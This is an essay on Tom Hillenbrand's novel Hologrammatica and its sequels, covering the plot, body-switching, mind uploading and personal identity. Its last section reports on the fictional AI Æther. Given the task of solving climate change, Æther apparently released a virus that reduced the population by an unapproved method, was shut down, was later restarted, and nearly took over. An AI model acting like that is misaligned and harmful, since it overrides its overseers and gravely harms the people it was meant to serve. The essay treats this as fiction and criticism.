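# Tom Hillenbrand's "Hologrammatica": mind uploading, body-switching and artificial intelligence

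## What happens in "Hologrammatica", and what kind of world is it set in?

Tom Hillenbrand's *Hologrammatica* is a German science fiction thriller set near the end of the 21st century, in which a London investigator looks for a missing programmer. People in this world lay holograms over streets, clothes and faces, and some have replaced their brains with small computers that let them move from one body to another. Kiepenheuer & Witsch published the 560-page book on 15 February 2018. The publisher lists it under the series title "Aus der Welt der Hologrammatica" (from the world of Hologrammatica) and offers foreign publishers an English sample of the opening chapters, translated by Shaun Whiteside.

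Hillenbrand worked as an editor at the news site SPIEGEL ONLINE, according to the author's note in his later novel *Thanatopia*, and first found a wide readership with crime novels about a chef from Luxembourg. His earlier science fiction thriller *Drohnenland* (2014) dealt with mass surveillance. *Hologrammatica* shows a society reacting against such surveillance with new privacy laws, as Henderson (2024) points out in *Nothing but a Vessel*, a scholarly chapter on the body in Hillenbrand's thrillers.

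### A hot and half-empty Europe

Henderson dates the story to 2088, as do several Goodreads reviewers. But Juliette Perrotte, the missing woman, is 37, and the investigator takes her for five or six in a beach photograph captioned "Corsica, winter 2060", which would put the story in 2091 or 2092. The sequel is set in 2091, so he has probably misjudged her age. If the story is set in 2088, she was about nine in the photograph.

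The climate has made much of the planet unpleasant and some of it deadly. Death Valley has just recorded 71 degrees Celsius. Paris reaches 26 degrees on an April morning and will be unbearable in four or five weeks. The rich like the country around Tromsø, in northern Norway, because it stays cool in summer.

There are also far fewer people. A computer search finds that 10.3 million people, a quarter of one percent of the world's population, have digitized brains, which puts the world's population at about 4.1 billion. The narrator mentions a plague in passing, and a reader on Goodreads explains that a virus lowered the birth rate. Housing is cheap as a result. Juliette owns an attic flat in a sixteenth- or seventeenth-century house in the Marais, in the old centre of Paris, and even office workers can now sometimes afford such a place.

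The streets around it are deserted at dawn, but Chinese and Siberian tourists will fill them later in the day, since Paris at least has some value as a museum. Only the old and the destitute remain in lesser cities in the south and centre of EURUS, the federation that has absorbed France and the Rhineland.

Everybody else has moved east to Siberia, or wants to, "to make their fortune or at least not get sunstroke", as Hillenbrand's narrator puts it. This migration, the "Sibtrek", was well under way twenty years before the story and continues. Two new settlements with room for four million people have opened near Yakutsk, and planners expect them to hold five times as many. Siberia has also become fashionable. Juliette keeps a book on the new Siberian cuisine in her kitchen, and rich young Parisians use Russian words in their small talk.

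The nation states have fallen apart, and federations have taken over most of their territory. Luxembourg's ruling family had understood early that asteroids would one day be worth mining. When the old order collapsed, Grand Duke Charles I moved his seat to a space station, Berg Orbital, and declared himself ruler of the asteroid belt. The powers on Earth accepted this partly because he offered them large amounts of platinum, palladium and cobalt in return. His son, Charles II, is the richest man in the world, and the gossip press calls him the "Kieselkaiser", the Pebble Emperor.

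Most federations sell passports to anyone who can pay, and papers for nearly uninhabitable territories such as Australia cost less than a month's wages. Passports no longer carry photographs, Henderson notes, and most people choose their own names; one character goes by 77C Faucheux. An investigator therefore learns little from a person's papers.

### The holonet

The investigator learns even less from a person's looks. The holonet permanently projects images over most of what people see, and they use it every day like make-up. Householders spread "holopolish" over worn floors and scratched furniture. When a lawyer visits the investigator late in the evening in an uncreased suit, he suspects that she has smoothed it digitally, and perhaps her face as well. For bigger changes, people start with something blank. Juliette's wardrobe holds matt white suits that can display any cloth or pattern.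 Small companies rent standard offices, move to another city every few months for a better subsidy, and project the same rubber plant and employee-of-the-month certificate over each new set of rooms.

An image changes only how a thing looks. When the investigator designs himself an Indian costume for a party, he would like to turn his plain cap into a maharajah's turban, but he drops the idea because a man in a cap doesn't carry his head like a man under a heavy turban. Similarly, a miniskirt can pass for a ball gown until its wearer moves, because she can't feel a long skirt swing and so won't walk as if she were wearing one.

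The images belong to numbered levels, and special glasses called "stripper goggles" remove some of these levels from view. The investigator owns a level III pair. When he puts it on in Juliette's flat, a scratch appears on the chest of drawers and the parquet looks more worn. Then he steps onto the balcony to admire the Eiffel Tower and can't find it. Terrorists blew up the steel original fifty years earlier, and the city replaced it with a hologram twice as tall so that people could see it better. Public buildings are level IV, and his goggles remove that level too. When he takes them off, the tower reappears. Later he looks through the goggles at the photographs in Juliette's album, which remain visible because they are real prints glued onto paper.

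Level II covers people, and his goggles don't work on them, though anyone with the right glasses can look behind a false wall. Software that strips the image from a person's body exists, but by law only the police may use it, and they need a court order.

This kind of false face is called a holomask, a holographic disguise that covers a person's whole appearance. Wearers have to put on a brassard, a coloured armband that warns other people, but masks can be hacked to work without one. The investigator keeps about fifty hacked masks, including an electrician, a traffic policeman and a tramp, which he admits is "a bit illegal". The rule also covers only holograms. At a party, he watches a dancer with a monkey's head and assumes that the head is a projection. Hours later, he realises that the man wore no armband. The dancer was a clone, and the head was real.

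Places without the holonet are known by the English name "Naked Space". A reader on Goodreads quotes a scene in which the narrator sees a London Underground platform without it. He sees the dirt and the crowd's red noses, pimples and crooked teeth, and realises that he had more or less forgotten what was there. The sequel, *Qube* (2020), has a far larger area of Naked Space in the northern Yukon, where the road signs are metal and nobody projects advertising.

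### A detective by default

The investigator, Galahad Singh, is a quaestor. Quaestors only look for missing people, which keeps them busy, and don't handle divorces or other private detective work.

Singh, the narrator, has heard that at the start of the 21st century it was almost impossible to disappear, because surveillance technology could trace anybody within seconds. The authorities disconnected all of this technology after the Turing incident, a disaster with an AI. The designers of the holonet then built it so that individuals leave as few traces as possible, and it deletes their data echoes after a short time. Singh approves, because otherwise he would "be out of a job."

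The footage still available to search is patchy. Millions of people film public space from their houses or clothes and sell the recordings, at a few cents for a few thousand hours. Singh buys some of these streams and has his Amanuensis, the limited search assistant that people use in place of stronger AI, compare them with pictures of the missing person. A good holomask defeats this comparison, and a second body is even more effective because a court order can have a holomask removed but not a physical face.

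Singh's fees reflect how much he thinks a human can add to a search. He charges a thousand Eurodollars a day for ten days of work in person, then a thousand a week for an automated search based on what he has found out. If somebody hasn't turned up within the ten days, the chance of finding them at all is below one percent. He uses the time to learn the person's habits, because he reasons that nobody can hide in a remote motel for ever. Sooner or later they have to eat, stretch their legs or give in to some craving, and it helps to know which one. Luck helps too. Another target, a stockbroker who had swindled his employer out of millions and fled from his wife, left a suitcase on the baggage belt at an American airport, and Singh found it more or less by accident.

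He is no better at the work than the machines that once did it in seconds. His trade exists because people decided to do without them.

Singh tells most of the story in the first person and the present tense, in a voice that is vain, sarcastic and often self-mocking. He plays the saxophone badly while a holographic John Coltrane watches. He is gay, part Bengali and part Irish, and has bouts of depression. When he has to function, he treats them with a drug released into his blood by spoken command. His family is very rich, which he hides from people he meets. According to a reader on Goodreads, his father has rebuilt photosynthesis in artificial trees and wants Singh to take over the company.

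Singh has little idea how the technology around him works, so other characters explain it to him and the reader. He also gets history wrong. He credits one invention to a pharmacologist called "Kindred P. Dick" and thinks the idea is more than 150 years old. Henderson traces it to Philip K. Dick's novel *A Scanner Darkly*, published in 1977, only 111 years before the story is set. The mistake is a joke for science fiction readers, and also a reason to treat Singh's remarks about the past with some caution.

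### The search for Juliette Perrotte

The case begins after ten at night, when Pierrette Mumeishi, a lawyer from Paris, rings Singh's doorbell in Camden. She says she represents Chenelle Perrotte, a wealthy woman whose only child, Juliette, has vanished. Juliette writes software at Cryptocarbon, a small firm that encrypts digitized minds. She missed a meeting with her boss on 14 April. Mumeishi sets the odd condition that Singh may talk to anyone except the mother, whose health, she says, has suffered.

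He takes an overnight self-driving car and reaches Juliette's address by half past three in the morning. Her flat suggests somebody clever, untidy and melancholy. The Goyas in the corridor look genuine, and she has Chekhov and Camus on the shelf. A picture is missing from the photograph album, with only traces of glue above the caption "Unmistakeably father and daughter". In the desk he finds an invitation to a party that evening.

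Then he hears the lift and hides in the wardrobe. He watches through the slats as a woman kneels at the bedside table. She has brown hair and a leather jacket. A moment later her hair is fairer and the jacket is a velvet blazer, and soon she has a different face. She is wearing an everyman suit, an invention Singh credits to his pharmacologist. Like any other holographic suit, it projects clothes, features and hairstyle, but it keeps changing them, too slowly for a casual observer to notice, so witnesses can't describe the wearer. The images come from a database of millions of people, and the software matches them to the local population, so the wearer looks mostly East Asian in Beijing and mostly European in Moscow. Such suits are close to military equipment, and Singh thinks an assault rifle would be easier to buy. He can imagine secret services and the Moscow mafia buying them, so he concludes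 that somebody powerful is also looking for Juliette.

The intruder uses an old trick, rubbing a pencil over the top sheet of a blank notepad to bring up the marks of whatever Juliette last wrote, then tears off the sheet and leaves. Singh does the same on the next page and gets five letters with gaps: "A me d a".

At his hotel, Singh uses a half-legal account to look up Juliette's father in the population register. Jacques Perrotte disappeared twenty years ago. Before going to sleep, Singh also checks, "more out of habit than hope", for news of somebody he calls Percy, whose photograph hangs on the wall of missing people in his London flat. Singh will say only that it is a long story. A reader on Goodreads explains that Percy is his brother, and Singh thinks Percy would have made the better heir to the family firm, Avalon. *Thanatopia* returns to the brothers and opens in the summer of 2049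 with Percy, aged twelve, on a boat off Crete. He has tricked Galahad Singh, then seven, out of his place on board, and he keeps seeing his little brother on the shore, shouting that he hates him. The brothers' names come from Galahad and Percival, the knights who search for the Holy Grail in legend, which is rather bitter for Singh because he finds people for a living but cannot find his own brother.

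At Cryptocarbon, later that morning, 77C Faucheux tells Singh that Juliette was in charge of one of the firm's most important projects, which he won't describe. He confirms that she was a quant, a person with a computer in place of a brain. Until Singh asks what else is missing, it seems not to have occurred to Faucheux that she might have taken research with her. The first theory is industrial espionage. This is bad news for Singh, because if Juliette planned her escape, she would have prepared it well. In her place, he would have had a clone made in secret, moved into it and stored his own body somewhere. But a quant has to return to the original body within 21 days, and three have already passed.

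The party is a costume ball for the very rich. A woman who introduces herself as Francesca tells Singh that Juliette owned many clone bodies, apparently not for sex, and that gossip connects Juliette's mother with Berg Orbital, the Pebble Emperor's space station. At a second, more private party, Francesca changes into a male body, returns as Francesco, and spends the night with Singh. The next day Singh goes back to Juliette's flat disguised as a pizza delivery man to find out where she keeps her clones. He finds six passports in a biscuit tin. Passports in this world have no photographs, so these would suit a woman with several bodies.

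The mother turns out not to be the real client. One Goodreads reader writes that Singh is working for Juliette's father, and another says he is working for the Pebble Emperor. If both are right, the two are the same man, which would explain the missing photograph and the mother's money. Francesca, or Fran, turns out to be an agent too, working for an authority in Paris that hunts for forbidden AI. Singh falls in love with Fran without ever learning what her or his original body looks like.

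Readers mostly avoid revealing the twists, so the order of the later episodes is less certain than their content. Singh breaks into a house in Florida, travels briefly into space and has to deal with holograms that carry swords. A big scene takes place at Le Mans, the French motor-racing town. He also comes across the "crashers", people who die in illegal car races and have themselves restored in new bodies to do it again. At one point he knowingly walks into a trap, and somebody pulls him out of the water.

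A second programmer links these events. According to Kiepenheuer & Witsch, Juliette had been in contact with him before she vanished, and the two were trying to uncover a major secret. For a while, everything suggests that he has kidnapped her. But the more Singh finds out about him, the less sure he is that the programmer is human.

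## How does mind uploading work in the novel, and is it the same person in a new body?

Juliette Perrotte was born human, but like every quant, she let surgeons replace her brain with a walnut-sized computer that runs a digital copy of it. Scientists first copied a whole brain this way about forty years before the story. Singh, who still has his original brain, finds the idea "a bit suspect".

### From brain to cogit

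Singh describes the operation in a few unfriendly sentences, but Hillenbrand shows it in detail in the prologue to *Qube*. A person who wants to become a quant goes into an artificial coma and lies for 24 hours in a special MRI machine, which records the brain at very high resolution. Technicians build the cogit from this recording and load it onto a small quantum computer, the e-Cephalon. A surgeon then programs a robot to open the skull, remove the entire brain and insert the computer. This takes about half an hour. A nurse then tips the old brain into a recycler.

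Perrotte's firm, Cryptocarbon, encrypts the cogit during the first scan, so no unprotected version ever exists. Her boss, Faucheux, compares the encryption to a Russian doll. Anyone who breaks the first shell can copy the cogit, but needs the codes for the second to run it in a vessel. Even then, the third shell stops them from reading the cogit's contents. The keys are also quantum-encrypted and change as soon as a hacker looks at them. Faucheux, who sells the product, calls a cogit basically impossible to crack.

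The third shell may protect less than he thinks. A thief who had broken the other two couldn't read Perrotte's memories, but could wake her in a vessel and ask about them.

To change bodies, a quant sends the cogit by radio to a second e-Cephalon in the head of a vessel. The root body stays behind. Faucheux doesn't tell Singh whether the transfer deletes the program in the first skull or leaves a switched-off copy there.

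### Twenty-one days

A quant who stays away from the root body for more than 21 days suffers a braincrash, which destroys the cogit's entire data structure. At the same moment, the vessel dies of anaphylactic shock, an extreme allergic reaction. A cogit run on a computer without a body crashes within milliseconds, as Faucheux explains in the opening chapters. Singh jokes about the 21-day rule by using the German verb *fremdgehen*, which normally means cheating on a partner, for staying out too long. Whiteside's English translation can't fully preserve the pun.

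He also applies the rule to his case. Perrotte missed her meeting on 14 April, and it is now the 17th. If she moved into another body on the day she vanished, she must be back by 5 May, eighteen days from now. But she had worked from home for the two days before the meeting, so she may have left as early as the 12th, which would make the deadline 3 May.

Singh reasons that if she misses the deadline, she won't be dead. Somebody will have to load a backup into her root body, and she will lose her memories of the past 21 days. This figure assumes that she made her last backup just before she left.

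A few pages earlier, Singh had said that a quant who stays away too long dies, and he doesn't notice that he has changed his mind.

Quants themselves seem relaxed about it. Francesco, the man Singh wakes up beside after the party, tells him that people can swap as often as they like if they return to their original body within three weeks. He says every swap carries a small risk of a braincrash, but with regular backups "you're on the safe side". When Singh asks whether a crash is unpleasant, Francesco says it is quite unpleasant but you can't remember it afterwards, so it is unclear how he knows.

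His confidence about frequent swaps also looks misplaced. Henderson points out that psychologists in *Qube* advise against changing bodies so often. After too many swaps in a short time, Fran suffers from "vessel vertigo" and no longer knows where or who she is.

Backups don't make anyone immortal either, because, as Singh describes it, a restored cogit has to go back into the root body, which ages. A quant can at most spare that body some wear. In Hillenbrand's *Thanatopia*, a doctor recommends the operation to an overweight police inspector of nearly 75 so that his own body can rest while he takes holidays in others. If somebody destroyed a root body while its owner was in another body, the owner would presumably have at most three weeks to live, however many backups there were.

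### Bodies to buy and bodies to rent

Before he goes back to Perrotte's flat, Singh sits in a café and reads up on the trade in vessels. The very rich order theirs from a clone designer. Most other swappers buy ready-made ones, from a fairly limited range because the market is still small. Anyone short of money can rent, and Paris has two "Kloneries" for this. Renters don't know what the last customer did with the body, and they usually have to send their cogit through the shop's network, which requires a lot of trust in the firm. Singh concludes that a wealthy encryption expert like Perrotte would never rent and must keep her own vessels somewhere.

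A holomask is a much cheaper way to look different, and so far only a quarter of one percent of people have become quants. In *Qube*, the share has risen to about ten percent, according to Henderson. If the world's population is roughly the same, that is some 400 million people, a fortyfold increase within a few years. Such a rise is hard to reconcile with the prices. The inspector in *Thanatopia* guesses that the operation and three or four vessels cost a million, though he admits he doesn't really know. But the army of EURUS pays for its soldiers' operations, and the inspector's assistant wore out several vessels on active service.

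The most popular models are small Asian women and strong Black men, a choice Henderson says could hardly be more stereotypical. She also describes the "vessel vixens", escorts who upload themselves into a body the client has chosen from a catalogue. For clients who want complete discretion, the escort makes a backup beforehand and keeps no memory of the meeting.

Quants call everyone else "sponge-heads", who call them "airheads" in return. The German word for "airhead", *Hohlkopf*, literally means "hollow head", a nearly accurate description of Quants. Singh uses the insult freely, including for the woman he is looking for.

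### The Descartes conundrum

Nobody in the novel knows why a cogit needs its root body. Faucheux calls the puzzle the Descartes conundrum, after the philosopher René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate things that somehow act on each other. Programmers are searching for the place where mind and body interact. If they found it, they might be able to change or cut the link, and people could then live forever by moving into a freshly cloned body every few decades. Faucheux calls this the Holy Grail and expects it to take decades, perhaps centuries. He admits that nobody even knows how a brain works, only how to copy one and run the copy.

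Singh asks where Descartes thought mind and body met. Faucheux replies that Descartes first said the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain, and later said they met through God, which Faucheux takes to mean that Descartes had no idea. Faucheux's history is shaky, since Descartes still argued for the pineal gland in *The Passions of the Soul*, published in 1649, a few months before his death. Historians more often connect the appeal to God with later followers such as Nicolas Malebranche.

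The name is also slightly misleading, because the rules count against the idea that a mind is a separate thing that happens to live in a body. A cogit can't go without a body for even a second, and after three weeks it needs one particular body. Whatever it needs from that body can't be in the brain, because surgeons have thrown the brain away, including the pineal gland, which Descartes considered the seat of the soul.

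Henderson complains that Hillenbrand builds much of his plot on this problem without examining the deeper connection between mind and body. She asks what marks each leaves on the other, and whether a body isn't valuable because nobody can replace it. This is a fair criticism of a book that explains the matter in two pages of conversation. But she also calls the original body just one of many vessels to which the cogit occasionally returns. The novel's rules better support her suggestion that a body is valuable because it is irreplaceable, since the root body is the only one a quant can't replace.

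Characters in both novels try to get around the 21-day limit. Henderson describes a plot line in which some want to extend it, perhaps indefinitely, which would be a form of immortality.

### Francesca comes back as Francesco

Singh first sees a swap at the private party. Francesca, whom he has known for one evening, leads him into a side room where ten naked bodies, five men and five women, lie lifeless on tables. They have drips in their arms and clips on their fingers. The room reminds him of a morgue. She has noticed that he isn't interested in women and asks which of the men he likes best. He chooses one with freckles and copper-coloured hair. She takes him to another room, tells him to pour himself a drink, and leaves.

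Later, the freckled man walks in and says "Here I am again." The voice, the body and the way it moves are different, but Singh feels that he can still recognise her. He says "Francesca?" and the man tells Singh to call him Francesco.

This is a weak test of identity, because Singh had picked the body and knew who would be coming back in it. He might have "recognised" anybody who spoke the right first line. Still, he never seriously doubts that this is the person he met on the sofa. The next morning they carry on from where they were, and when Francesco goes to get dressed, Singh half expects Francesca to return.

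His desire doesn't follow the person in the same way. He had turned Francesca down, but he wants Francesco at once. He hesitates at the thought that there is a woman inside this man. Then it occurs to him that Francesca might have been a man all along, a sort of drag queen he happened to meet in a female vessel. He would like to know before they go any further, because "one has principles", but he doesn't let the question stop him.

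It isn't clear what he would need to find out. He seems to assume that the sex of the root body settles what Francesco really is, even though he has never seen that body and feels nothing for it. He couldn't politely ask about it either, because, as Henderson explains, the one taboo question is what a quant looks like in real life. Later he still prefers Fran in a male body, and the pronoun changes with the vessel. Henderson finds this less daring than it looks, because the available bodies are always clearly male or clearly female.

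In the morning, Singh asks Francesco whether he chose his own name and immediately feels silly, because Francesco has, in a way, made up his whole person.

### The prince and the torturer

Philosophers have argued about cases like this for more than three centuries. Faucheux mentions only Descartes, and Henderson doesn't discuss John Locke, Bernard Williams or Derek Parfit, so the comparisons with those three here don't come from Hillenbrand or Henderson.

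In a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, Locke imagines that the soul of a prince, with all the prince's memories, enters the body of a cobbler whose own soul has just left. Locke thinks everyone would agree that the result is the same person as the prince, responsible only for what the prince has done. But it is not the same *man*, by which Locke means the same living human animal. Locke holds that a person's identity extends as far back as his consciousness of his own past.

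Singh treats Francesco just as Locke would. The vessel even removes an awkward part of Locke's story, because no cobbler has to give up his body. But Locke's theory has uncomfortable results once people can choose what to remember. A detective in Hillenbrand's *Thanatopia* tells of a thief who tried to steal a Van Gogh in New York, found the doors locked and shot himself. He was in an unregistered vessel, so the police had a dead clone and a broken computer. If he had made a backup that morning, the man who woke up from it would have no memory of the attempted theft, and by Locke's standard he wouldn't be the person who committed it. Locke saw a similar problem with drunkards who forget what they did. He thought human courts were right to punish them, because a court can't tell real forgetting from pretence, but he believed that nobody would have to answer on Judgment Day for what he knew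 nothing of.

Williams tried to shake people's confidence about the prince. In "The Self and the Future" (1970), he describes a machine that gives A's memories and character to B's body, and B's to A's. Before the swap, the experimenter announces that he will give one of the two resulting people $100,000 and torture the other, and he asks A to choose selfishly which one gets the money. It seems sensible for A to want it to go to B's body, because he expects to be in it.

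Williams then tells the story differently. Someone says he will torture you tomorrow, but will first wipe out your memories, then change your character, and finally give you the memories of another living person. You would still fear the pain, and might well fear it more than before. This is what happens to A in the first story. Williams cautiously leans towards the view that a person stays with their body, and thinks a selfish A should choose to have B's body tortured.

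Williams's argument is less of a problem for the operation than for the swap. He accepted that somebody might store the information from a man's brain in a device, repair or even renew the brain, and put the information back, and he thought it exaggerated to insist that the man couldn't have his old memories. Something similar happens to a quant. But suppose that Perrotte, before leaving in a vessel, lends her root body to another quant, which should be possible because that body has the same kind of computer in its head. Somebody then tells her that he will torture the borrower. Francesco would say that this is bad luck for the borrower, but on Williams's second telling, Perrotte has reason to be terrified.

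The 21-day rule ties each quant to one body, but it shows only that the quant needs that body, which is not enough to support Williams. A diver needs the air in her tank without being that air. If Faucheux's colleagues ever solve the conundrum, they may find that the root body supplies something just as ordinary, or that part of the person never left it.

### Survivor or successor?

Parfit's thought experiments in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) are closest to the novel's technology. In one, he imagines that a scanner on Earth records the exact state of all his cells and destroys his body. It radios the record to Mars, where a machine builds an exact replica out of new matter. In the branch-line case, a newer scanner leaves him alive, and he can talk to his replica over an intercom, but the scanner has damaged his heart and he has only a few days left. Parfit argues that what matters is that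 somebody will carry on his memories, intentions and character, not whether the replica is really him. He considers having such a replica about as good as ordinary survival.

Hillenbrand's *Qube* contains something very like the branch-line case. The journalist Calvary Doyle has a scan made and leaves instructions in case he suffers a serious head injury. Then somebody shoots him in the eye. The surgeon thinks he can save most of Doyle's brain, and expects a narrower field of vision and some clumsiness but, with luck, no major mental damage. A lawyer then appears as a hologram, a courier brings a computer already loaded with the scan, and the surgeon reluctantly gives up a plan he is sure would have worked. The brain goes into the recycler, which the surgeon calls a waste.

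Everyone afterwards says that Doyle survived. But he had spent the months before the shooting on a big investigation, and he now knows no more about it than the agents who want to know what he found, apparently because the scan is too old. The surgeon removed the brain that held those memories while it was alive and probably treatable, and they are now lost. Unlike Parfit's replica, the new Doyle wakes up only after the old one has gone, so the two never have to talk to each other, which makes it easier for everybody to speak of one man who has had an operation.

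Perrotte's case would be milder. If she crashed on 5 May and were restored from a backup made on 14 April, she would remember all of her 37 years except the last three weeks. Parfit compares the end of the branch line to taking a sleeping pill that wipes out the memory of the last half hour before sleep. The person won't remember lying awake, but few people would call this death. Three weeks is longer, and Perrotte may have spent them doing the most important thing in her life. The Perrotte who made the backup would survive as the restored woman, but for the Perrotte who felt the crash coming, that woman would be more of a successor, with her flat and passports but no memory of what had happened.

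The question of identity gets harder if a thief breaks the first two shells and runs a second Perrotte while the first is still around. Both remember the beach in Corsica, and each thinks she is Juliette. They can't both be the same person as the woman who was scanned, because then they would also be the same person as each other, and one may be in Paris while the other is in Yakutsk. Williams used an argument of this kind in the 1950s against the view that memory is enough for identity. Parfit accepts that neither copy would be her, but replies that she would have lost very little, since two people would carry on her life.

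In Hillenbrand's world the two women would also have only one root body between them. They might take turns in it, each returning before her three weeks were up, and neither Faucheux nor Francesco says anything that rules this out. If they couldn't agree, the one who got home first could lock the other out until the other's time ran out. She would survive, but that wouldn't show that she had been the real Juliette.

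*Thanatopia* begins with police in Vienna pulling a dead woman out of the Danube. She has the same DNA as a body that a walker found two days earlier, buried just beyond Bratislava. Both women seem to have been quants. The inspector suspects that one of them was "real", which matters for his job because destroying a vessel may count only as damage to property, though lawyers disagree about this. His pathologist can tell a clone from an original by the traces that unnaturally fast growth leaves in its cells. But the test only dates the body, so it can't show whether somebody was living in the clone when it died. The trail leads to the "Deathers", who, according to the publisher's summary, repeatedly murder clones of themselves.

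## Why is powerful AI restricted in the novel, and what does the story say about machine minds?

In the novel, a qube is the small quantum computer in a quant's head. Æther, the AI behind the Turing incident, also ran in a qube, a small blue one. The authorities fired cruise missiles at Æther's qube, but Juliette Perrotte is allowed to carry hers around Paris.

Singh refers to the incident in the opening chapters without explaining it. Hillenbrand explains more at the start of the sequel, *Qube*, partly through the narrator and partly through a documentary that Fran watches. The documentary is by Calvary Doyle, the journalist who loses his memories when a surgeon replaces his brain.

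### What Æther did

According to Doyle, Æther started work in 2045 in an underground installation on the Île de la Possession, an uninhabited volcanic island under UN administration. The only picture of the installation is a pencil sketch that the computer technician Leslie Woo smuggled out, which shows a spherical room, empty except for a blue cube on a pedestal. Æther could analyse a problem as complex as climate change by itself, work out a technical solution and carry it out. The cube became a symbol of hope. Then Æther "went crazy", as Doyle puts it, and in 2048 an explosion destroyed the installation, buried the cube and left the island contaminated with biological weapons.

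Doyle is careless with details. Later in the same film, he dates the first shutdown to 2045 and says it was done with cruise missiles. The narrator puts the incident more than fifty years before 2091, which is earlier than Doyle says Æther was switched on. Doyle also places the island in the South Atlantic, although the real Île de la Possession is in the southern Indian Ocean. Even so, Fran's boss thinks hardly anybody has come closer to the truth about Æther's later return.

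"Went crazy" may also be the wrong description of Æther. Wulf Krueger, a reader on Goodreads, writes that Æther was supposed to solve climate change, but proposed an uncomfortable solution and then did something else. He credits Æther, rather than humanity, with slowing the warming. He doesn't reveal what it did, but another reader writes that a virus reduced the population so much that the climate catastrophe stopped. If both are right, Æther probably made the virus, which might also explain the biological weapons. In that case it had done its job, though by a method nobody had approved.

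Readers' accounts differ on whether the virus only lowered the birth rate or killed people outright. Secretly making people infertile would be a grave wrong, but killing billions of them would be worse.

The incident also kept governments busy for years. Hillenbrand gives this as one reason nobody stopped the Grand Duke of Luxembourg from declaring himself ruler of the asteroid belt.

### The agency that hunts AI

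Fran works for UNANPAI, the United Nations Agency for the Non-Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence, which enforces an international treaty against AI. The federations also have their own "Turing laws". The agency's name recalls nuclear arms control, and a woman in Doyle's film compares AI to the atomic bomb, saying that the plans are known but building one takes a great deal of work. UNANPAI makes it harder by controlling the use of qubes and registering all programmers. Perrotte, a programmer with a qube in her head, is presumably on record for both reasons. When a courier brings Doyle's new brain to the operating theatre, the surgeon's assistant checks that it has a UNANPAI certificate.

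The woman in the film belongs to a community that collects theories about Æther. She calls UNANPAI the "AI Stasi", after the East German secret police, and says that it is allowed to watch anybody, in almost every federation, without asking a judge. The ordinary police need a court order just to look behind a holomask. The woman is not neutral, but the agency's treatment of Doyle supports her claim. Its hackers break into his computers, and its London office plans to burgle his flat and install cameras, although the director, Riverrhine Hardhouse, thinks he probably won't build an AI himself. Doyle has only criticised the agency and talked to a lot of people.

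Other people do try to build a powerful AI. Fran has spent four months undercover in a sect whose members expect their saviour to be born from a machine and had begun to build it. The members are now in an open prison in Death Valley.

UNANPAI keeps its most sensitive files on paper because it believes an AI could get at anything people store digitally, however well they protect it, but could not reach paper. Hardhouse therefore briefs Fran in a log cabin in the Yukon, where he has ring binders and a dial telephone. Fran is a quant, so once she has read a paper file, its contents are in a computer, a gap in the precaution that nobody in these chapters mentions.

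### A search engine on steroids

The ban leaves a lot of automation in place. Cars drive themselves, and the holographic John Coltrane in Singh's flat listens to him play and tells him this attempt was better. A robot operates on Doyle's head, but the surgeon plans the route to the bullet himself and marks it with a holographic pen for the robot to follow.

The Amanuensis, the search assistant everybody uses, has similar limits. Perrotte's mother searched an immense number of data sources with hers and found nothing, so she concluded that her daughter must be the victim of a crime. Singh tells the mother's lawyer that an Amanuensis is "not very clever". Singh is unimpressed when the lawyer replies that her client has the best one money can buy, and he calls his own a search engine "on steroids".

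It is still useful. In the novel's opening chapters, it recognises a Goya, finds Singh a car to Paris and tells the hotel which photographers he likes to see on the wall. It also works out that one of the pictures in Perrotte's album was taken on a tennis court near Tromsø, but Singh has to work out what this means. Rich people spend their summers there, and Perrotte's mother apparently never had a job or inherited anything, so the money must have come from the father.

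An Amanuensis can still recognise faces. In *Qube*, Fran photographs a stranger in the street and has her name by the time she sits down on a park bench. People have more privacy mainly because there are fewer records to search. One reader on Goodreads writes that collecting data is now completely taboo. Doyle still doesn't trust the arrangement. He used neither an Amanuensis nor holographic paper for his big investigation, since "who knows who's reading along". He kept all his notes in his flat, which burned out the night after somebody shot him.

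The ban on AI means people have to manage the climate without a machine like Æther, mostly by moving somewhere cooler. Human engineers are still working on the problem, and Singh's father makes artificial trees, but Parisians still leave the city before summer. If Æther did slow the warming, the survivors kept that benefit when they banned AI. They gave up any help a second Æther might have provided, but also avoided the risk that it would use the same methods.

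### An opponent who may not be human

Singh's suspicion that the second programmer isn't human connects the case to this old disaster. Readers of the book confirm that he ends up facing an AI. One describes a simple missing-person case that grows to involve AIs that supposedly rule the world, and another mentions abandoned secret islands. These readers avoid saying exactly who the programmer is.

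In the sequel, signs appeared in 2088 that somebody had restarted Æther. UNANPAI sent a team to the Île de la Possession, where they found the machine in full working order. This time they fixed explosives to the cube as well as the walls. The public calls the episode Turing II. Fran helped to stop it, and when Doyle's actors walk towards the installation and enter the spherical room, Fran's hand shakes too much to hold a coffee cup.

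Most readers place Singh's story in 2088 too, so the raid is very probably its climax. If so, the programmer would be Æther, or someone or something working for it.

If Perrotte was in contact with Æther, then Æther had a connection to the outside world and had been using it for some time. This would contradict Doyle's claim that humanity survived in 2088 only because the island was too remote for Æther to connect to the world's data networks.

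Perrotte's work may explain Æther's interest in her. She encrypted digitized minds, and an AI that broke this encryption could copy some ten million people or read their memories, including everything Fran had seen in those paper files. It might even put a different mind into their bodies. Krueger lists "body-stealing monsters" among Singh's enemies, and another reader on Goodreads warns that getting past the encryption could have dire consequences. This doesn't prove that Æther wanted Perrotte for her codes, but her profession probably had something to do with it.

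Even people who know about the raid still disagree about what Æther wanted in the end. The narrator of *Qube* says UNANPAI destroyed Æther just before it could take over the planet. Doyle believes it was ultimately on humanity's side.

The UN refuses to reveal who restarted Æther. The woman in Doyle's film knows three main theories: that it woke up by itself after forty years, that criminals or a large company switched it on, or that UNANPAI staged the whole thing because it was about to lose much of its budget. Fran mutters that suspecting a Russian crime syndicate is completely wrong, and doesn't comment on the other theories. Readers call the ending of *Hologrammatica* open, and one calls it a cliffhanger. Hillenbrand's sequel starts from the possibility that a second qube exists, with another superintelligence inside.

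### Would people give up control?

Hillenbrand's publisher advertises the novel with a question: if AI can solve the world's problems, "are we ready to give up control?"

If the readers' account is right, Æther did more about the climate in a few years than governments had managed in decades. Doyle thinks people should perhaps build a new AI. In his film, some experts believe Æther could have been a protector and friend of humanity, and other people argue that the time has come for a better and safer AI. Krueger goes further and finds Æther's solution so brilliant that no real government would have opposed it. Governments would have looked the other way, he writes, and blamed the AI if the truth came out. He means this as an objection to the plot, but it also describes fairly well what happened, since the world destroyed the machine and lived with the results.

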